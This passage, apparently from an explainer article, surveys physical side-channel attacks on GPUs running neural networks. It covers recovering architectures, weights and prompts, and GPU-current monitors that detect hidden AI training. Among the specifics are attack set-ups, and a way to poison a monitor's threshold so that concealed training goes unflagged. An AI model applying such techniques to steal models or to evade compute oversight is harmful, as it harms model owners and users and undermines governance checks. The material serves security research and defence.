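# Electromagnetic and power side-channel attacks on GPUs running neural networks

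## Neural networks on GPUs and the physical signals they give off

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers designed the first GPUs to draw images, but GPUs are now the dominant hardware for neural networks. The current a GPU draws varies with what it is computing, and the changing current produces magnetic fields and radio waves around the chip and its cables. Someone who measures the power draw or the fields can learn about the computation without breaking into any software. Security researchers call such a physical by-product a side channel. A trace is one recording of a side channel, made while the GPU runs a network on some input.

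Power draw and electromagnetic signals can reveal a network's architecture, learned parameters or inputs, according to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of the field. How much researchers have recovered in practice depends a lot on the hardware. They have extracted parameters from networks running on small embedded GPUs, such as those on the NVIDIA Jetson boards used in cameras and drones. On desktop graphics cards, they have recovered architectures but have only a proof of concept for extracting parameters.

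### What an attacker is after

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The basic element is an artificial neuron, which computes

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x values are the inputs, the w values are the weights, b is a bias and f is an activation function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In a dense layer, every neuron uses every input. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, over an image and computes a weighted sum with the same weights at each position.

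The designer of a network chooses its architecture, which is the number, types, order and sizes of its layers. Settings that fix the shape of a layer, such as the size of its filters or the stride with which they move, are called hyperparameters. Training then sets the weights and biases using example data. The attacker measures the GPU's physical signals during inference, when the trained network runs on new data.

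A good architecture takes time and energy to find, as Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* Companies often treat the result as confidential, and some charge for every query. Knowing the architecture also helps an attacker who wants to fool the network rather than copy it. They can train a similar network, look for inputs that it gets wrong, and try the same inputs on the original. Spam and virus filters are obvious targets. Many products, however, use a published architecture, which an attacker can simply look up.

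In those products, the value lies in the weights. Training them takes a labeled dataset, which may be proprietary, and days or weeks of computation on many GPUs, so owners often treat trained models as trade secrets, as Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) note in *BarraCUDA*. Training can cost tens of millions of dollars, according to Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) in *Kraken*. An attacker who has both the architecture and the weights has a working copy of the model, but the largest models have billions to trillions of weights, which makes stealing them all very difficult. *Kraken* describes a possible shortcut for models that developers have adapted from an open-source base with LoRA (Low-Rank Adaptation), a common method that changes only a small set of weights. Because the base model is public, a thief needs to steal only that small set. Weights can also be sensitive because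 a network trained on patients' medical records may encode some of their contents, as Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) warn in *CSI NN*.

Inputs usually belong to the person using the model, not to its owner. *CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the same work, describes a public network that processes secret medical records. *Leaking at the Edge* (Pankner, Gnad and colleagues) mentions biometric features and medical images. With language models the inputs are prompts, and people sometimes run a model on their own device to keep their prompts private, but that may not be enough. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) used electromagnetic measurements to recover words that a small language model generated and the rough meaning of the prompts. They targeted the CPU, or general-purpose processor,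 of a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, so the result does not directly apply to GPUs.

The attacker's goal also affects where they have to be. To recover the weights, an attacker can buy the product, open it at home and measure it for weeks. Recovering a stranger's inputs requires getting a probe or an antenna near a device while its owner is using it, and the attacker may get only one recording of each input.

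### How a GPU runs a network

Maia and colleagues describe the running of a network as a series of steps. A step is one operation, such as a convolution, a normalization, an activation function, or pooling, which shrinks the data. Software frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow turn each step into a GPU function, a program that the computer launches on the GPU. (NVIDIA's programming platform, CUDA, calls it a kernel, which confusingly is also a common name for the filter of a convolution.)

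The calculations within a step do not depend on one another, so the GPU can do them in parallel. The next step needs their output, so it cannot start until they have all finished. This waiting is called synchronization, and much of the chip is idle during it.

A GPU runs many copies of a function at once. Each copy, called a thread, works on its own piece of the data. The GPU assigns threads in blocks to its streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the repeated processing units of an NVIDIA GPU. Each SM then divides them into warps, groups of 32 threads that execute the same instruction together. In the two Jetson boards that Horvath and colleagues attacked in *BarraCUDA*, an SM has four sub-units with their own registers (small, fast stores that hold the numbers in use), so it can issue instructions to four warps every clock cycle. The older board, the Jetson Nano, has one SM. The Jetson Orin Nano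 has eight, and a desktop GeForce RTX 4090 has 128.

Most of the arithmetic in a network is matrix multiplication, including convolution, which software commonly rewrites as a matrix product. Newer GPUs have units called Tensor Cores inside each SM that multiply small matrices in one instruction. The Jetson Nano has none, while the Orin Nano has 32.

The test network in *Kraken* is small enough to be a convenient example. Its first layer has 32 filters of 3 × 3 weights, or 288 weights in total. The GPU runs the layer with 512 threads, grouped into 16 warps and spread over four SMs. Every SM uses all of the weights but on different parts of the input. A single Tensor Core instruction multiplies a 16 × 16 matrix of inputs by a 16 × 8 matrix of weights. All 32 threads of a warp supply these numbers from their registers, and each thread gets four of the 128 results back in its own registers.

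This parallelism makes a GPU's signals harder to interpret. A simple microcontroller does one multiplication after another, so at any moment its signal reflects a single pair of numbers, whereas a GPU's signal is a sum over hundreds or thousands of multiplications. The timing is also uncertain, because the scheduler does not always run a given warp in the same clock cycle. The attacker may also not know how the software has arranged the work. TensorRT, NVIDIA's framework for fast inference, times several implementations of a layer and picks the fastest, and *BarraCUDA* had to reverse-engineer the resulting GPU code before attacking it.

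### From switching transistors to a measurable signal

When charge moves onto or off a transistor's gate, current flows, which consumes power and produces electromagnetic radiation (Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, *Differential Power Analysis*, 1999). One transistor has a negligible effect, but a GPU switches enormous numbers of them in time with a clock. Different instructions switch different circuits, so the total current varies with the instructions the GPU is running.

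The most direct way to measure the current is to put a small resistor in the supply line. The voltage across the resistor, divided by the resistance, gives the current. This means cutting into the circuit. A magnetic sensor avoids that, because every current has a magnetic field around it. For a long straight wire the Biot–Savart law gives the strength of the field as

B = μ₀I / 2πr

where I is the current, r is the distance from the wire and μ₀ is a constant. A change of one ampere, measured five millimeters away, changes the field by about 40 microtesla, which is roughly the strength of the Earth's own field. A real power cable also contains return wires, whose current runs the other way and cancels part of the field, and the cancellation gets worse with distance. So the sensor has to sit close. Maia and colleagues placed theirs within a few millimeters of a graphics card's power cable.

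The sensor turns the changing magnetic flux into a voltage, and a recording of that voltage is the trace. Each step of the network draws current in its own pattern, often distinct enough to tell apart by eye. The signal drops sharply while the GPU synchronizes between steps, which shows where each step begins and ends.

The signal gets stronger as more of the GPU's cores are busy, so processing several inputs at once (a batch) strengthens it. Once all the cores are working, a larger batch only makes each step last longer. Maia and colleagues found that batches of about 64 to 96 images gave a clear enough signal for networks that classify photographs of the usual size.

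Voltage regulators and capacitors between the power cable and the chip even out fast changes in the current, so much of what happens within a single clock cycle never reaches the cable. A small probe directly over the chip avoids this problem and also picks up one area of the chip more strongly than the rest. For *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues held their probe over or beside one sub-unit of an SM, because it contains the registers that receive the Tensor Core results.

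At larger distances the useful signal comes from clocks. A clock is a steady electrical oscillation that keeps circuits in step, and some of it escapes as radio waves. When the GPU's activity changes, the strength of the escaping oscillation changes with it. Radio engineers call an oscillation of this kind a carrier, and an AM station does the same thing on purpose with sound. Kocher and colleagues remarked in 1999 that even a simple AM radio could pick up strong signals from many cryptographic devices. *Kraken* models the radiation of a GPU as

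s(t) = A(t) cos(2πft + φ)

where f is the frequency of the clock, φ is its phase, and A(t) is the changing strength, the only part that carries information about the computation. On the RTX 4090 in the experiments, f was 2,565 MHz. To record the oscillation itself, an instrument has to take several billion samples a second. A software-defined radio tuned to f can shift the signal down in frequency and keep only A(t), and for this 4 million samples a second were enough. The clock of the GPU's memory radiates much more strongly than the clock of its cores, but the stronger signal is not always the one an attacker needs.

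### Near field and far field

Close to a source, much of the energy in the electric and magnetic fields stays near it, and the fields fade fast with distance. This is the near field. In the far field, beyond it, energy travels away as radio waves, and their amplitude falls only in proportion to distance. An attacker in the near field usually needs a probe almost touching the hardware, while one in the far field can use an antenna. A common formula puts the boundary at

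R = 2D² / λ

where D is the largest dimension of the source and λ is the wavelength. The formula comes from geometry. At a distance R, a wave from the edge of the source has to travel about D²/8R farther than a wave from its center. The boundary is the distance at which this difference has shrunk to a sixteenth of a wavelength, so that waves from all parts of the source arrive almost in step.

In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues apply it to the RTX 4090. They take the source to be the die, the piece of silicon that holds the GPU, with a largest dimension of 2.5 cm. At 2,565 MHz the wavelength is about 12 cm. This gives

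R = 2 × (0.025 m)² / 0.12 m ≈ 0.01 m

or about one centimeter. Their antennas stood 25 cm and 100 cm away, so on this reckoning both were far outside the near field.

They caution, however, that the die may not be the part that radiates. Because the formula squares D, a 30 cm length of circuit board or cable radiating at the same frequency would move the boundary out to 1.5 meters, with both antennas inside it. The formula is also a poor fit for sources much smaller than a wavelength. The usual estimate for those is λ/2π, about 2 cm here, so the answer for the die hardly changes. The uncertainty is mostly about what to call the region. It matters more to an attacker that the antenna picked up a signal from a meter away, through a pane of glass.

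### Signals from operations and signals from data

In 1999, Kocher and colleagues distinguished between two sources of variation in power consumption, and this distinction still determines what an attacker can recover. The sequence of instructions causes large variations, while data values cause smaller ones that are sometimes lost in noise.

Their example was a smart card running the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that repeats the same operations in 16 rounds, all of which were visible in a single power trace. The effect of one bit of data was much smaller, about 40 microamperes, which was several times less than the normal scatter of the measurements at that point. To detect it, they guessed part of the key, worked out what a certain bit inside the cipher would have been in each trace if the guess were right, and sorted the traces into two groups by that bit. They then subtracted one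 group's average from the other's. If the guess is wrong, the grouping is close to random and the difference shrinks toward zero as the number of traces grows, but if it is right, a spike remains. They showed clear spikes with 1,000 traces.

A GPU's physical signals reveal a neural network's architecture because they vary with the kind of operation being run. A convolution draws power in a different pattern from a pooling step, and a large layer takes longer than a small one or occupies more of the chip. Two networks with the same layers but different weights launch the same GPU functions on the same number of threads, and their signals at the power cable look alike. Maia and colleagues found that the signal they measured depended on the kind of operation and the size of the input, not on the particular numbers. They checked this with PyTorch and TensorFlow on several GPU models. A cable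 recording can therefore reveal a network's layout, but no analysis can recover the weights from it if they have no measurable effect on the recording.

To recover weights, an attacker needs a signal that changes with their values. One such signal is the power a register uses when a new result, which depends on the weights, overwrites an old one. The register uses more power when more bits flip (the number of flipped bits is called the Hamming distance). This effect is tiny compared with everything else the GPU is doing, so in *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues tuned their radio to the core clock, even though the memory clock was much stronger. They judged that data in the cores was more likely to affect the clock that drives the cores. Inputs are also values, so recovering their content generally requires the same kind of signal.

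Researchers often check for such an effect with a leakage test before they attempt an attack. They record one set of traces with fixed data and another with random data, then compare the two statistically. A clear difference means that the data affects the signal somewhere, but it does not necessarily mean an attacker can recover the data from the signal. Many published studies report a positive leakage test without demonstrating a full attack.

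A recording from the Raspberry Pi experiment contains signals from both the model's architecture and the token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. In the trace of one generated token, Alhalawani and colleagues could see the architecture: the lookup of the previous token, the 16 transformer blocks that make up most of the model, and the final multiplication that scores the possible next tokens. They could not see which token the model had produced, so they trained a classifier on more than 84,000 labeled traces to identify it from a list of 50 sensitive words.

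The two kinds sometimes overlap. If a program takes a different path for different data, its operations depend on the data. Some smart-card software branched on individual bits of the key, so an attacker could read those bits from the sequence of instructions. Sizes also fall between the two kinds. The number of tokens that a language model generates is a property of its output, but it appears in the signal as the number of times a pattern repeats, once for each pass through the network.

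### From smart cards to neural networks

Power analysis began in cryptography. In June 1998 Kocher announced on a mailing list that the power consumption of a device such as a smart card correlates with the operations it performs, and that this correlation can be used to recover the device's keys. By their 1999 paper, Kocher and colleagues had extracted keys from almost 50 products. For the next two decades, most work on power and electromagnetic side channels aimed to recover keys, and it produced the tools that people now use on neural networks.

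In *CSI NN*, Batina and colleagues applied these tools to neural networks running on two microcontrollers, the 8-bit ATmega328P and a 32-bit chip with an ARM Cortex-M3 processor. They opened the package of the 8-bit chip to get a cleaner signal, held a near-field probe over it, and fed the network known inputs.

The researchers worked out the network's structure mostly by inspecting the traces visually. Multiplications and activation functions leave different patterns, so they could count the neurons. They identified each activation function by its duration. On the 8-bit chip, ReLU took about 6 microseconds on average, sigmoid 189 and softmax 814. They recovered the weights by correlation analysis, using about 1,000 traces per weight. For each candidate value, they predicted the signal it would produce for the known inputs, then kept the candidate that best matched the measurements. Once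 they had all the weights in a layer, they could calculate its output and use that as the known input to the next layer, working through the network from front to back. They found the boundaries between layers by testing whether a neuron's signal fitted better with the current layer's inputs or its outputs.

The copies scored almost as well as the originals. On the Cortex-M3, a handwritten-digit recognition network with four hidden layers of 200 neurons each scored 98.16%, and its copy scored 98.15%. A small convolutional network for color images scored 78.47% and its copy 78.11%, though recovering its weights took up to 50,000 traces. The 2018 version of the work also describes the reverse problem, in which the attacker knows the network and recovers an input from a single measurement.

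Batina and colleagues suggested that their method would transfer directly to GPUs, where others had already demonstrated side-channel attacks. The transfer proved harder than that because the method relies on microcontrollers doing their multiplications in sequence. When Horvath and colleagues began *BarraCUDA*, attacks on GPUs had recovered network architectures but no weights.

Like GPUs, Google's Edge TPU runs networks in parallel. It is an accelerator, a chip built almost entirely for neural-network arithmetic, and Google publishes hardly anything about its internals. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) attacked it in *TPUXtract*. They removed the fan and heat sink from a development board, scanned the chip's surface in a 10 × 10 grid for the strongest signal, and worked out from the signal's spectrum that the chip runs at 500 MHz.

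Earlier attacks mostly trained a classifier in advance on traces of known networks. This approach scales poorly because a layer's signal depends on the size of its input, and so on all the layers before it. Kurian and colleagues counted 5,528 plausible configurations for a single layer and tens of millions for two consecutive layers, so they identified the layers one at a time. They ran each of the 5,528 candidates for the first layer on the same type of chip, slid the resulting traces along the victim's trace, and kept the candidate whose trace had the highest correlation. Then they fixed that layer and tried every candidate for the second.

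The attack recovered the hyperparameters of 18 real networks, ranging from 28 to 242 layers, with an average accuracy of 99.91%. The few mistakes were small, such as inferring 963 neurons instead of 965. The attack takes about three hours per layer, so the 242-layer network would need roughly a month.

The accuracy figure assumes that the attacker correctly guesses how the layers connect. All but one of the 18 networks have branches, where the chip adds or joins the outputs of two earlier layers. The trace shows that this happens but not which layers are involved. For additions, the researchers could identify the layers by setting weights in the victim's own network to zero, but an attacker would need a lot of access to do that. This method failed for joins.

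NC State's press release, *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, describes the result as the theft of a model and says the researchers recreated a functional version of it or a very close surrogate. The paper, however, lists as a limitation that the attack does not extract weights or biases. A thief with only the network's layout would still have to recover the weights another way or train the network on their own data.

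## Recovering a network's architecture with a sensor at the power cable or chip

Maia and colleagues recovered the architectures of networks running on desktop graphics cards, using one recording per network from a $3 magnetic sensor at the power cable. Their attacker runs no software on the victim's computer, has no prior knowledge of the network, and sees neither the input values nor the results. The attacker knows the size of the input, owns a GPU of the same model with the same software, and can run any network on that GPU to learn what signals it produces.

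The attack first uses a neural network to divide the trace into steps and label them. Other neural networks then estimate each layer's hyperparameters from its part of the trace, and an optimization program adjusts the estimates until neighboring layers fit together.

### Labeling the steps

The sensor takes 47,000 voltage readings a second, and a classifier assigns each reading to one of twelve kinds of step, such as convolution, max pooling or ReLU. A single voltage isn't enough to identify the step, so the classifier needs context, such as the fact that pooling usually follows a convolution. Maia and colleagues used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a sequence one element at a time and retains information from the elements it has already processed. It runs through the trace in both directions, so each label depends on the readings before and after it. It handles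 128 readings at a time, which is about 2.7 milliseconds.

To train the classifier, the researchers needed traces with a correct label for every reading. PyTorch and TensorFlow can log when each GPU operation starts and ends, but the log and the sensor run on different clocks. They therefore began each recording with a short burst of intense GPU work and used the resulting spike to align the two records. They recorded 500 networks this way, with 70,933 steps in total. Some were random designs, and others were variants of VGG and ResNet, two families of image classifiers.

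Most of the classifier's mistakes are in very short steps, close to the limit of what the sensor can resolve. For instance, the classifier may label a single activation function as two different ones in a row. A few cleanup rules merge neighboring steps of the same type and delete any pooling step that comes before an activation function and any activation function larger than the convolution before it.

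On an NVIDIA Titan V, the classifier labeled 96.8% of readings correctly. This is accuracy per reading rather than per step, and convolutions make up three-quarters of the readings because they take so long. The classifier detected convolutions with an F1 score of 0.99 (F1 combines missed and false detections, and a perfect score is 1). It did much worse on short or rare steps, scoring 0.59 for the sigmoid function and 0.50 for average pooling.

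Edit distance is a better measure of whether the attack worked. It is the number of steps one would have to add, delete or relabel to correct the recovered sequence, here divided by the number of steps in the real network. Maia and colleagues tested 64 networks that were not in the training set, including random designs of 30 to 50 layers, some smaller networks, and ResNets with up to 101 layers. The attack recovered 40 of the 64 sequences exactly, and the mean edit distance was 0.118. The exact recoveries have a distance of zero, so the other 24 must have averaged about 0.31, or almost one correction for every three steps in the real network.

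Even a few wrong steps can lower a recovered network's accuracy. The researchers altered AlexNet, an older image classifier, by different numbers of steps and trained each version on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color images in ten classes. With five edits, a distance of 0.28, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 77.1%.

### Estimating the size of each layer

The sequence of steps does not include the hyperparameters. To predict them, Maia and colleagues trained a separate small network, with two dense layers of 1,024 neurons, for each combination of layer type and hyperparameter. They prepared its input by cutting the layer's part of the trace into N equal windows, averaging each, and appending the total duration. They did the same for the next step, which gives 2N + 2 numbers in all. They included the next step because an activation function or pooling step has to process the layer's entire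 output, so the work it does reflects the size of that output.

They tested these networks on 1,804 convolutional layers. The estimates of filter size, stride, padding, input size and output size were each right about 96% to 97% of the time. But a network with 30 convolutional layers has 150 such values, and if the errors were independent, the chance of getting them all right would be about 1%. A single error can also produce a network that cannot run, because one layer's output no longer fits the next layer's input.

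### Making neighboring layers fit

The hyperparameters of a convolutional layer determine the size of its output. For a square image, Maia and colleagues give the formula as

s_out = ⌊(s_in + 2β − γ(k − 1) − 1) / α + 1⌋

where s_in and s_out are the widths of the input and output in pixels, k is the width of the filter and α is the stride. The padding β is the number of blank pixels added on each side of the image. The dilation γ is the spacing between the filter's weights, which is 1 for an ordinary filter. The brackets mean rounding down. The padded image is s_in + 2β pixels wide and the filter covers γ(k − 1) + 1 of them, so the formula counts the positions where the filter fits as it moves α pixels at a time.

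The first layer of a standard ResNet, for example, takes an image 224 pixels wide and has a padding of 3, a filter width of 7, a stride of 2 and a dilation of 1. Its output width is

⌊(224 + 6 − 6 − 1) / 2 + 1⌋ = ⌊112.5⌋ = 112

To make all the layers consistent, the researchers look for the whole numbers x that minimize

Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ*)²

where xᵢ* is the first estimate of a hyperparameter, xᵢ is its final value, and the sum runs over the whole network. The final values have to obey the size formula in every convolutional layer. Each layer's output must match the next layer's input, and the first layer's input must match the known input size. The output of a convolution cannot be larger than its input, and filter widths have to be odd.

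A problem like this, with whole-number unknowns, is called an integer program. Integer programs can be very hard to solve, and this one is harder because the formula divides by the unknown stride and multiplies the unknown dilation and filter width. In practice, the stride is nearly always 1 or 2 and the dilation is usually 1, so the first estimates are reliable. Maia and colleagues keep the stride and dilation fixed, which makes the remaining constraints linear, and a commercial solver can then handle more than 1,000 hyperparameters at once.

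Suppose the first estimates for the ResNet layer are all correct except the padding, which comes out as 2 instead of 3. The formula then gives an output width of 111, but the estimates for this layer's output and the next layer's input are both 112. Keeping the padding at 2 would mean changing both of those to 111, a total squared change of 1² + 1² = 2. Changing the padding to 3 gives a total of only 1² = 1, so the solver corrects the padding.

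The method can still give the wrong answer. Suppose the padding estimate is correct but the filter width is estimated as 5 instead of 7. Changing the width back to 7 adds 2² = 4 to the objective, while reducing the padding from 3 to 2 adds only 1 and also gives an output width of 112. The solver will therefore choose a filter width of 5 and a padding of 2, which makes a working layer with the right output size but not the victim's layer. The integer program guarantees a network that can run, but recovering the right one still depends on good first estimates.

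### How close the copies came

Maia and colleagues reconstructed seven well-known image classifiers and trained the copies on CIFAR-10, with the same training data and number of passes through it as the originals. Most copies were about as accurate as the originals. Reconstructed from a Titan V recording, ResNet-101 scored 91.9% against the original's 91.6%, and VGG-11 scored 89.6% against 89.0%. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, a copy of ResNet-50 scored 61.8% against 62.6%. The AlexNet copies, however, scored about 85% on all four GPUs, while the original scored only 81.7%. An exact copy should score about the same as the original, so these copies probably differed from it.

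A thief without the owner's training data might not do as well.

The attack also worked between two GTX 1080 cards in different computers. A classifier trained on one card correctly labeled 94.5% of readings from the other. The researchers then took six cards, trained a classifier on five and tested it on the sixth. For comparison, they also trained a classifier on all six.

| Target card | Correct labels, target not in training data | Correct labels, target in training data |
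|---|---|---|
| GTX 960 | 61.3% | 96.5% |
| MSI 1060 | 77.4% | 88.6% |
| MSI 1070 | 83.4% | 93.4% |
| MSI 1080 | 87.1% | 91.7% |
| EVGA 1080 | 93.2% | 95.8% |
| GTX 1080 | 93.9% | 95.2% |

The three cards with the best results in the middle column are all versions of the 1080, so when one was the target, the training data included the other two. Accuracy was only 61% on the GTX 960, which belongs to an older generation. The researchers kept the software versions the same because they expected updates to change the signal. An attacker therefore needs to know roughly which card the victim has and what software it runs, or prepare for many combinations.

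### Using a copy to fool the original

Maia and colleagues also used their reconstructions to fool six CIFAR-10 classifiers. They trained each reconstructed network, altered images slightly until it misclassified them, and then tested those images on the original network. The images fooled the ResNets 84% to 99% of the time, depending on the network and the GPU. The success rate was 55% to 77% for the VGG networks and 57% to 68% for AlexNet.

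The researchers repeated the test, as a benchmark, with an attacker who knows the exact architecture but has to train their own weights. This attacker's success rates were 92% to 98% for the ResNets, 60% and 74% for the two VGG networks, and 63% for AlexNet. The reconstructed architecture was therefore about as useful as the real one.

How much the recording improves on guessing the architecture is less clear. An attacker who mistook a ResNet-34 for a ResNet-18 would still have succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 92% with the right architecture. Images made with a ResNet-18 worked better against a VGG-16 (87%) than images made with another VGG-16 (74%). The recording made the most difference for AlexNet, where no wrong guess worked more than 40% of the time.

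### What the method depends on

The attacker has to know the input size. Maia and colleagues assume the attacker also knows the batch size, although recovering the sequence of steps does not require it. Small batches give a weak signal, so a camera that processes one frame at a time would be harder to attack, and the researchers suggest small batches as a defense.

The method is also meant for networks whose layers mostly run in a simple chain. As with the Edge TPU, a trace does not show which earlier results go into an addition. ResNets have shortcuts that carry an earlier result past some layers and add it to a later one, but an attacker can fill these in from the published design. Maia and colleagues do not handle networks with more complicated branches. A defender could exploit the same limitation by adding steps whose results the network never uses.

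The GPUs in these experiments date from about 2015 to 2017. The test networks had convolutional, dense and recurrent layers, but no attention layers, which are central to the transformers used in today's language models. Software that speeds up inference merges some steps into one, which changes their signals, so the attacker would also have to train the classifier on merged steps.

Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black Box*, recovered architectures from the radio emissions of five high-end consumer GPUs. Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Energon*, recovered details of transformers, such as their layers and attention heads, from GPU power and temperature readings that an ordinary user of the machine can access.

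### Probing the chip of a Jetson Nano

A probe over the chip gives a more detailed signal than a sensor at the cable, but the attacker has to open the device. Two groups have tried such a probe on the Jetson Nano, whose GPU has 128 cores.

Chmielewski and Weissbart (2021), in *On Reverse Engineering Neural Network Implementation on GPU*, removed the heat sink and moved a probe over the chip by hand until they found a good spot. They recorded a billion samples a second, more than 20,000 times as many as Maia and colleagues. They targeted a small CIFAR-10 classifier with two convolutional layers followed by dense layers, running in PyTorch. They had the board send an electrical signal at the start and end of each inference so they knew when to record. An attacker with someone else's device would have to find the inference in the recording some other way.

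The researchers looked at the traces and measured how long each part took, without training a classifier. Every dense layer produced its own peak, so they could easily distinguish networks with four, five and six dense layers, even though repeated interruptions by the operating system shifted the peaks.

The number of neurons was harder to recover. A GPU computes many neurons at once, so an extra neuron makes a layer slower only if the GPU is already fully occupied. If the GPU can do N multiplications per clock cycle, the number of inputs times the number of neurons must exceed N before the layer's duration depends on the number of neurons. On a chip as small as this one, most layers exceed that limit. The researchers varied one layer from 30 to 100 neurons and averaged 50 measurements for each size. The duration grew roughly linearly, but the measurements were too noisy to detect a difference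 of one neuron.

They identified activation functions by duration, as Batina and colleagues had done on a microcontroller. For a layer with 4,704 outputs, ReLU took 33.5 microseconds on average, tanh 36.0, sigmoid 43.3 and softmax 124.5. Softmax took less than four times as long as ReLU, compared with over 100 times as long on the microcontroller. Over 50 runs, the slowest ReLU and the fastest tanh both took 34 microseconds.

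These durations also depend on how many values the function processes, so the attacker has to know the size of the layer first. The durations for ReLU and tanh differ by only about 7%. If the duration grows in proportion to the size, a 7% error in the size would be enough for the attacker to mistake one function for the other.

Chmielewski and Weissbart left recovering filter sizes, strides and weights for future work. They had far more detailed traces than those from the power cable but recovered less about each layer, mostly because they relied on visual inspection and simple timing.

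### Recognizing a known model

When a product uses a published architecture, the attacker only has to find out which one it is. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) tried this with 15 published image classifiers on the Jetson Nano, including seven versions of EfficientNet, four of MobileNet and three of DenseNet. The networks ranged from 2.5 million to 43.3 million parameters. The researchers ran them in TensorRT and slowed the GPU's clock to 76 MHz.

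The networks were easy to tell apart even by eye. Those in the same family, such as the three DenseNets, produce similar patterns but can be distinguished by how long they run. To automate the process, the researchers made eight copies of each architecture with different random weights. They used traces from five copies to train and validate a small convolutional network, then tested it on 900 traces from the other three. It identified the right architecture 99% of the time. Since the test copies had new weights, the classifier must have learned to recognize the architecture rather than particular weights.

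This task is much easier than Maia and colleagues' task. The attacker has to know that the target is one of the 15 networks, and a random guess would be right one time in 15. If the product uses a different network, the attack fails because the classifier will still pick one of the 15. The researchers also used the same board for training and the attack, so the experiment does not show how well the classifier would work on another Jetson Nano.

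*SoK*, a survey of physical attacks on neural networks by Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), distinguishes attacks that recover a network's components, such as the types and number of layers, from attacks that rank known models as candidates. It puts the work of Maia and colleagues and of Chmielewski and Weissbart in the first group, and the test with 15 networks in the second. Recognizing a known model can still be valuable, because the attacker can download a working copy if the owner used the published weights as well as the published architecture. If the owner trained their own weights, the attacker learns only which public design the network uses.

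Reconstruction also relies on assumptions about what networks usually look like. According to the survey, attacks that recover architectures all assume square filters, and most assume a stride of 1 or 2. Both assumptions are usually true, but some networks use filters of other shapes. The survey compares a 1 × 4 filter with a 2 × 2 filter on a 224 × 224 image. With a stride of 1, the layer needs 198,016 multiplications with the 1 × 4 filter and 198,916 with the 2 × 2 filter, a difference of less than half a percent. On an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured, the two traces looked almost the same except for a slight difference in timing. An attacker who had never considered the 1 × 4 filter could easily mistake it for the square one, but could probably tell them apart with examples of both.

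Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues also sketched a way to reconstruct a network that is not on the list. The attacker would run only the first layer on their own board, then the first two, then the first three, and see how the trace changes. Kurian and colleagues later attacked the Edge TPU in a similar way. On the Jetson Nano, Horváth's group showed the method only for a network with three dense layers of 32 neurons each. They removed the layers and activation functions one at a time and marked where each began and ended in the trace. They expected that covering all common layer types and sizes would take much more profiling.

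### Telling training from inference on a data-center GPU

Two 2026 studies measured the supply current of an NVIDIA H200, a data-center GPU, to find out what kind of work it was doing. If governments agreed to limit AI training, inspectors could use this method to check whether an operator was secretly training a model on a GPU that was supposed to run inference. They could use their own current probe instead of relying on software reports, which the operator could falsify.

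In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, five seconds at a time. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The weight update was the most recognizable part of training because the GPU draws less power while it waits on memory.

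Disguised training was harder to detect when the operator mixed small LoRA updates into a lot of inference. A classifier trained on other disguises detected between 48% and 88% of these traces, depending on the model. Adding a rule based on the brief dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98%.

A classifier of this kind needs examples of forbidden work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that needs only recordings of the work the operator has declared. The declared work was reading prompts, generating tokens and sitting idle, with a small language model of 168 million parameters. An isolation forest algorithm learns what these recordings look like and scores each new five-second window by how unusual it is. Kimpson used separate recordings of declared work to set the alarm threshold so that 5% of their windows exceeded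 it.

Kimpson hid training in several ways, such as alternating it with inference or running both at once. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training. As a continuous monitor, it raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked unusual. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the GPU was idle for all but about half an hour of that time, so the false-alarm rate during real inference is still quite uncertain.

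The monitor can fail in two ways if the recordings of declared work are incomplete. When Kimpson used only recordings of token generation, the monitor was in alarm 99.97% of the time that the GPU was idle, which inspectors would at least notice. They would not notice the second failure, which occurred when Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings that the algorithm learned from but included it in those that set the threshold. Idle time then looked so unusual that the threshold rose above the scores for training. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so it appeared to be working perfectly.

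An operator could cause a silent failure on purpose by training while the inspectors make their recordings. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the threshold hid one of the side-by-side runs completely. Inspectors could test the monitor by running ordinary training themselves. That would expose the failure caused by leaving out idle time, but not the deliberate one, because the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training.

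An alarm means only that the GPU is doing something undeclared. The monitor was also in alarm almost all the time when the GPU did ordinary non-AI work. The experiment covered one GPU and one small model. Kimpson did not tune the disguises to beat the detector, and left out the LoRA disguise that had given Gargiulo and Kulp the most trouble.

Both studies classify workloads and do not extract models. They show that the supply current of a modern data-center GPU carries information about its work, mostly at frequencies below about 20 kHz. The cheap sensor that Maia and colleagues used samples fast enough to cover that range. But distinguishing training from inference is a much coarser task than finding individual layers, and neither study tested whether a model's layers are visible in the H200's current.

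## Recovering a network's architecture from radio emissions at a distance

To put a sensor at the power cable or chip, an attacker must get to the computer and usually open it. But some of a GPU's emissions cross a room and pass through walls. In *CLAIRVOYANCE* (2022), Liang, Zhan and colleagues used these emissions to identify the layers of two image classifiers from 2 meters away, reading the traces by eye. In *Peering Inside the Black Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues automated this process with an attack they call ModelSpy, which works from up to 6 meters away.

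### Why the memory system's signals travel

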